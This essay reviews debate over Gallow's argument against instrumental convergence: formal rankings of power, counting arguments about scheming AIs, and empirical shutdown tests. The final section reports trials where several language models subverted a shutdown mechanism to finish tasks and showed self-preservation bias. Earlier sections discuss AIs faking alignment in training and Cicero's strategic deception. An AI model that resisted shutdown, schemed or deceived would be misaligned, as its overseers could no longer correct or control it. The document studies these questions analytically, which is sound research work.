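Tarsney avoids the problem of whole plans by defining convergence in terms of first acts, as the commenter wanted. He represents a decision as a branching tree and treats each act as a choice between subtrees. A subtree contains everything that could still happen after the act, including the agent's later choices, and the agent judges it by the best strategy it could follow there. A ranking of subtrees is weakly convergent if, for any two subtrees, an agent with random goals is at least as likely to take the higher-ranked one. It is strictly convergent if the agent is always more likely to take the higher-ranked one, and absolutely convergent if the agent does so with probability 1.

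Tarsney then compares four ways of ranking subtrees by power. A subtree that offers everything a rival offers and more is strictly convergent, as he proved for the simplest case. If a subtree widens the available probability distributions in every direction, so that the agent can do a little better whatever it wants, the convergence is absolute. He thinks all-purpose resources such as money, energy or computing power might come close to doing this. The other two rankings let one relabel the outcomes before comparing subtrees, so they measure how wide a range the agent can choose from, regardless of which outcomes it contains. With relabelling, a wider range in every direction is strictly rather than absolutely convergent, and a merely larger set of options is only weakly convergent.

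Tarsney applies the first two rankings to survival. A dead agent can have no further effect on the world, and a living one could usually get the same result by doing nothing, so staying alive offers at least the same outcomes and normally more. This assumes that being dead and being alive but idle lead to the same outcomes. In Gallow's grand world decisions they never do, because no world can result from two different acts. No subtree can then contain everything another offers or widen the range in every direction, because each leaves out the worlds that belong to other acts. Only the weakly convergent ranking still applies. How much Tarsney's results count against Gallow's therefore depends partly on whether a model should let agents care about their acts in themselves.

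Tarsney doesn't assume independence. He requires only that any two outcomes can swap values without affecting the probabilities, that no region of possible utility functions has zero probability, and that the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent between all outcomes. This removes the condition that the readers disliked, but they wanted some outcomes to be more closely linked than others, and the swapping condition rules that out. An agent that met Tarsney's conditions and scored whole histories in the three-step world would still improve first only a third of the time.

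These assumptions also leave many choices unpredictable. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of subtrees can be convergent in even the weak sense while its strict comparisons are convergent in a strict sense. His proof compares two kinds of power. Suppose there are ten outcomes. One act lets the agent rule out any one outcome and gives it an equal chance of each of the other nine. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/12 and leaves the rest at 1/12 each. An agent that is easy to please, with nine outcomes worth 1 and one worth 0, prefers to rule out the bad one, for an expected utility of 1 instead of about 0.92. An agent that is hard to please, with one outcome worth 1 and nine worth 0, prefers to raise the probability of the good one, for an expected utility of 0.25 instead of about 0.11. Without knowing which kind of agent is more common, we can't say which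 act an agent with random goals is more likely to prefer.

Hard-to-please agents also show that Proposition 3 needs symmetry around the average. Suppose such an agent values only one of three outcomes, and can either have the first for certain or toss a coin between the second and third. It prefers the coin two times in three, because the outcome it wants is more likely to be one of those two. Gallow's second condition rules this out by making a world as likely to score a given amount above the average as the same amount below it.

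Tarsney concludes that the claim that power is a convergent goal has some truth, though it may often predict little. He adds that in one sense the exact probabilities don't matter, because even a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about. That is a fair reply to anyone reassured by Gallow's even odds. But seeking power isn't always the same as taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each so deferential that the group would accept anyone's suggestion, so each has absolute power over the toppings. He expects power to become at least partly a contest when agents want different things and won't give way, but leaves open exactly when this leads them to disempower others.

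### What the published paper kept

Neither of the two main objections changed the definitions in *Instrumental Divergence*. Gallow still asks whether Sia has a better than 1/n chance of choosing an act from a menu of n and requires independent values, in the same words as before. He still applies Proposition 3 to whole contingency plans, and keeps both the strong claim in the introduction and the weaker one in the summary. This doesn't show that he considered and rejected the objections, since some may have reached him too late to affect the text.

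One small revision makes the definition of a bias less clear. In the draft's summary, Gallow says he has found three ways to predict Sia's choices "with better than chance", which became "with better than even odds" in the published version. But in his own example with three acts, the favoured act has a probability of about 38 per cent, which is better than one in three but well below even odds.

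## Trained goals and the bearing on real AI systems

### What "most goals" means

One commenter agreed with Gallow's conclusion but thought he had criticized the wrong part of the argument. The commenter disliked the independence condition and also complained that the draft didn't challenge the notion of a "randomly selected goal". The commenter called this notion and that of "most goals" "highly arbitrary at best and incoherent at worst". On this view, the only non-arbitrary measure over goals is the one induced by training, which is how likely the procedure people actually use to build an AI is to give it each goal. The commenter thought it "far from obvious" that this distribution is malign in the way arguments from instrumental convergence assume.

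The charge of arbitrariness is easiest to see in Bertrand's paradox, which *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a LessWrong post of May 2026, applies to AI goals. The paradox asks how likely a random chord of a circle, a straight line joining two points on it, is to be longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The probability is 1/3 if you pick the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if you pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if you pick the chord's midpoint at random from anywhere inside the circle. The question has no answer until someone specifies how the chord is drawn, and the same is true of questions about how likely a random goal is to have some feature.

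Gallow's model has a version of this problem. Suppose Sia can choose any of three prizes with certainty, and the value of every world follows the same bell curve. Sia then has a one in three chance of taking each prize. Now suppose we also describe the first prize by its colour, which is equally likely to be any of four. Taking that prize now leads to four possible worlds instead of one, so its expected utility is an average of four independent values, and the chance that Sia takes it falls to about 28 per cent. Gallow can answer that his worlds are complete histories and already include every such detail. But then every real act leads to an enormous number of worlds, and the sizes of his biases become very hard to work out. Proposition 3 avoids the problem, because each of any two acts is equally likely to be preferred to the other, however finely we divide the worlds.

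Thorstad finds a related weakness in the best-known theorems on power-seeking, which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. The theorems concern an agent that moves between states and collects a reward in each. "Most" in these theorems means most ways of shuffling a given set of rewards among the states. If one route offers a copy of every option on another route, plus others, at least as many shuffles favour the route with more options. Models often represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave, so most shuffles favour avoiding it.

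Thorstad replaces that state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can enter but never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most shuffles favour going there. A defender could accept this, but then designers would have an easy way to make agents harmless. Or the defender could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad is sympathetic to that reply, but it means giving up the kind of counting used to predict resistance to shutdown. Several readers gave Gallow the same reply about similar worlds.

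Another commenter on Gallow's draft thought that some arguments for AI doom "essentially ignore structure", and compared them to a misuse of the "no free lunch" theorem. Roughly, the theorem implies that no learning method beats any other when we average over all possible problems. But the problems people want to solve have patterns that a learning method can use, so some people misuse the theorem when they conclude from it that AI can't make much progress. Similarly, we may learn little about a trained machine by averaging over all possible desires.

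### Gallow's challenge to his critics

Gallow asked his doubting reader for a better distribution over desires, one that makes Sia likely to seek power and resources. He had chosen the most natural distribution he could think of and was "trying to be charitable to the thesis".

This challenge is difficult for anyone who argues from the vast space of possible minds, because the orthogonality thesis doesn't supply a distribution over goals and they must choose and defend one. If they argue instead from the goals that training is likely to produce, they need evidence about training, and the size of the space no longer matters. Gallow grants that Sia has desires and that they are drawn at random, to show that the predicted catastrophe still doesn't follow. The post's argument is therefore conditional, and it can succeed even if nobody ever builds an agent with random desires.

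The argument has less force against a defender of instrumental convergence who names a distribution of desires that produces it. In the three-step world described earlier, for example, desires that rise or fall steadily with the final total always make it best to improve technology first. The defender must then show that real machines' goals resemble that distribution. The commenter who favoured trained goals must likewise show what goals training produces, because "the measure that training induces" identifies a distribution without describing it. Doubt about whether that distribution is malign is not evidence that it is benign. Gallow closes by recommending empirical work on what desires future AI systems are likely to have, if they have any.

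### Counting schemers

The same dispute broke out on a larger scale in February 2024, over the fear that an AI might scheme, meaning that it would pretend to share its developers' aims during training in order to pursue its own later. Joe Carlsmith had set out a "counting argument" for expecting this in his report *Scheming AIs* (2023). He argued that a very wide range of goals could lead an AI to scheme and so score well in training, while an AI that doesn't scheme needs fairly specific goals to score well. In this sense there are "more" schemers, so other things being equal we should expect training to produce one.

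Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied with a parody. They cite an experiment in which a neural network was trained to add four-digit numbers using only 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that get all 992 examples right has more than 430 million digits. Nearly all of these functions get most other sums wrong. By the logic of the counting argument, the network should memorise its examples and fail on everything else. In practice, networks usually learn patterns that also work on new data.

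Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed that bad networks are possible by deliberately producing some that were nearly perfect on their training data but scored below 53 per cent on new data, where guessing would score 50. Ordinary training reached 98.5 per cent, although the bad networks were often close by in the space of possible settings. Belrose and Pope concluded that we can't infer what training will select by counting the possibilities of each kind. They put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously at "perhaps 0.1% or less".

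Carlsmith replied that he preferred a "hazy" version of the argument, whose conclusion is only that scheming deserves substantial weight unless we have some reason to think training selects against it. Suppose all we know about Bob is that he ate out on Saturday in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. It seems reasonable to give a high probability to Chinese food. Now suppose we learn that Bob also went out last week, in a city with a thousand cinemas, a hundred golf courses and one escape room, and played golf. Counting would have given the wrong answer about the golf, but Carlsmith doubted that this should change our guess about the restaurant very much. Evidence that Bob likes Mexican food would change it. Likewise, he thought the useful question was whether training actively disfavours schemers, and said that good evidence of this would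 make counting arguments matter far less.

A commenter in the LessWrong thread on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* pointed to a more specific weakness in the parody. A network that has only memorised sums fails on new ones. But a capable schemer would give the right answers on purpose, whatever its goal, so we can't infer its goal from good results. The success of neural networks on new data is therefore better evidence about their skills than about their goals.

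The commenter also thought that a proper count should give more weight to simpler goals. Another participant asked what the counting added if the weights decided the answer, and gave an example from a video game. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to go right instead of to collect the coin. Moving the coin in just a couple of per cent of training episodes was enough to make the agent learn the intended rule, even though astronomically many other rules would also have fitted the new training data.

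Belrose and Pope are right that we can't predict anything from the number of possible goals without some account of how training selects among them. Their figure of 0.1 per cent doesn't follow, because refuting an argument for a high probability doesn't give evidence for a very low one. Matthew Barnett agreed that the strict counting argument was very weak, but thought it too early for such confidence and suggested that training might itself reward AIs that scheme. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* takes a middle position, that counting gives some evidence, but weaker evidence the further it is from how developers train these systems. Only a tiny fraction of the sets of DNA that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution has produced legs again and again. We don't know how hard it is to set up a process that selects as reliably for machines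 that don't kill us.

### Later papers on Gallow's argument

Thorstad applies the same point to a single agent. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives an agent that prefers robbery, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have become such a person. He adds blackmail at −150 and murder at −500. If every way of assigning the four numbers to the four acts counts equally, a crime ranks first in three quarters of cases, up from half with two options, but listing more crimes doesn't make him any more likely to commit one.

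Thorstad presents this as an extension of what he calls Gallow's insight, that showing artificial agents will seek power in a problematic way requires more substantive assumptions about them. He thinks the missing assumptions concern how the systems are built, how well they learn and what environments they train in. He expects a superintelligence with imperfect training to learn that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. That expectation is also a substantive assumption, because an agent could learn what people consider right and still not care about it. His comparison with his own upbringing doesn't show that training a machine would make it care.

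In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) answers Gallow with an argument that doesn't use a distribution over goals. Clark derives an incentive to weaken human control from the assumption that an agent treats its goal as settled, but concedes that without a measure of the incentive's strength, the result is "an incentive, not a prediction".

### How readers understood the draft

The Center for AI Safety, which had funded the fellowship, described the draft to a general audience in its *AI Safety Newsletter #12* in June 2023. The Center wrote that the goals of real AI systems "won't be randomly chosen", so the paper is not an argument that AIs will never pursue power. It added that agents trained to get high scores in text-based games often lie, cheat and steal, and that agents that spread copies of themselves will have more influence on the future.

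The newsletter gives a good account of what the draft leaves open, but it overstates the mathematics. It says there is "no reason to think" an agent with random desires will seek power or preserve itself. Gallow is more careful, since he accepts that the bias he describes towards more choices may sometimes favour survival or power.

A commenter on Gallow's post quoted a later summary from the ML Safety Newsletter's list of top papers of 2023. This summary strays further from the text. It correctly reports the billionaire example and the point that useful things are not always worth pursuing. But it also credits the paper with the claims that other AIs would probably counteract any AI that sought dominance, and that developers can train agents to be averse to power. For the second claim, it cites work on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text-based games for testing whether agents behave unethically.

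Gallow's draft makes neither claim. He discusses how other agents might affect Sia's choices, but he doesn't model a contest between AIs. He also couldn't rely on training against power-seeking, since he is asking what Sia would do if nobody had carefully designed its desires. The commenter who quoted the summary objected to both additions without having read the whole paper. The commenter said that rival AIs might collude. They also called training a weak safeguard, because Cicero, Meta's system for playing the negotiation game Diplomacy, still learned strategic deception. These are reasonable objections to the summary, but they don't affect Gallow's argument.

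In another LessWrong discussion, one reader cited the draft to support the view that many of the site's inferences about AI risk might be false, since so many of them assume instrumental convergence. The same reader thought there was mostly no need to slow AI development. The draft can't support such broad conclusions, because Gallow says that the true parts of the thesis may give us reason to worry, and his results don't apply to arguments based on how training shapes goals.

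The reader who had found the paper hard to follow did not change their beliefs about orthogonality and convergence. They attributed this mostly to not understanding key parts of the argument, and suggested a two- or three-page introduction setting out its main assumptions and claims.

### Shutdown tests on trained models

One reader suggested checking Gallow's models against how real people behave. This wouldn't settle which distribution over desires is right, because evolution and upbringing shape what people want. If the models failed to predict human behaviour, that might show only that human desires are not a random draw, and Gallow never claimed they were. Researchers can, however, test whether trained AI systems do the things on Bostrom's list.

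The AI safety organisation Palisade Research ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 leading language models, giving them a task in an environment with a shutdown mechanism. According to *Existential Indifference* (2026), several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, subverted the mechanism to finish the task. Resistance reached 97 per cent even when the models were explicitly told not to interfere.

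Thorstad got a more reassuring answer from a much smaller, informal test. He asked GPT-4o whether, if it were a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it would consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave moral reasons. This shows that a trained model can recognise when a literal reading of its goal would be monstrous, but it is one model's answer to a hypothetical question, whereas the Palisade trials measured what models did when shutdown would have stopped them from finishing their work.

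A model may resist shutdown because training rewarded it for finishing tasks and it learned to remove whatever gets in the way, rather than because it wants to survive. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more specific test, which looks for logical inconsistencies in a model's decisions about software upgrades. The model judges the same kind of upgrade twice, once as the system already in use and once as its proposed replacement. If it invents drawbacks to switching when it would be replaced, but dismisses equivalent drawbacks when it would be the replacement, the difference suggests a bias towards itself. Even then, the bias might be a habit learned from human writing rather than a means to some further goal.

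There is also some evidence that the amount and kind of training matter. Perez and colleagues found in 2023 that larger models expressed stronger preferences for keeping their goals, and that more training on human feedback increased their stated preference for avoiding shutdown. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), a study of a small model's choices between continuing and stopping, cites these findings but cautions that choosing to continue doesn't demonstrate a self-preservation objective. If more training of one kind changes how models answer, researchers can measure the distribution that training induces and developers can alter it, as the commenter's objection requires.

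None of these tests can show what agents with random desires would do. Gallow's probabilities describe how often different draws of desires would favour an act. Repeating a trial on the same model mostly shows how consistently that model behaves, so 100,000 trials on 13 models don't amount to 100,000 draws. The models aren't 13 random draws either, since their developers train them on similar data for similar purposes. So a resistance rate of 97 per cent doesn't refute Gallow's figure of 50 per cent for a one-off choice, and a rate of zero wouldn't confirm it.

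*Instrumental Choices* (2026), a benchmark with 168 samples per model, tests agents in realistic computer environments with little prompting towards misconduct. Its rationale is that studying shutdown resistance and resource acquisition can help us understand the instrumental convergence thesis generally. That is reasonable if the thesis concerns the agents people are likely to build. But a high rate of resistance would not by itself show convergence, because all the models might have learned the same habit. A more direct test would be to train otherwise similar models towards very different goals, then vary whether staying on helped them achieve those goals. If they resisted shutdown only when staying on helped, that would be evidence that different trained goals lead to the same means.
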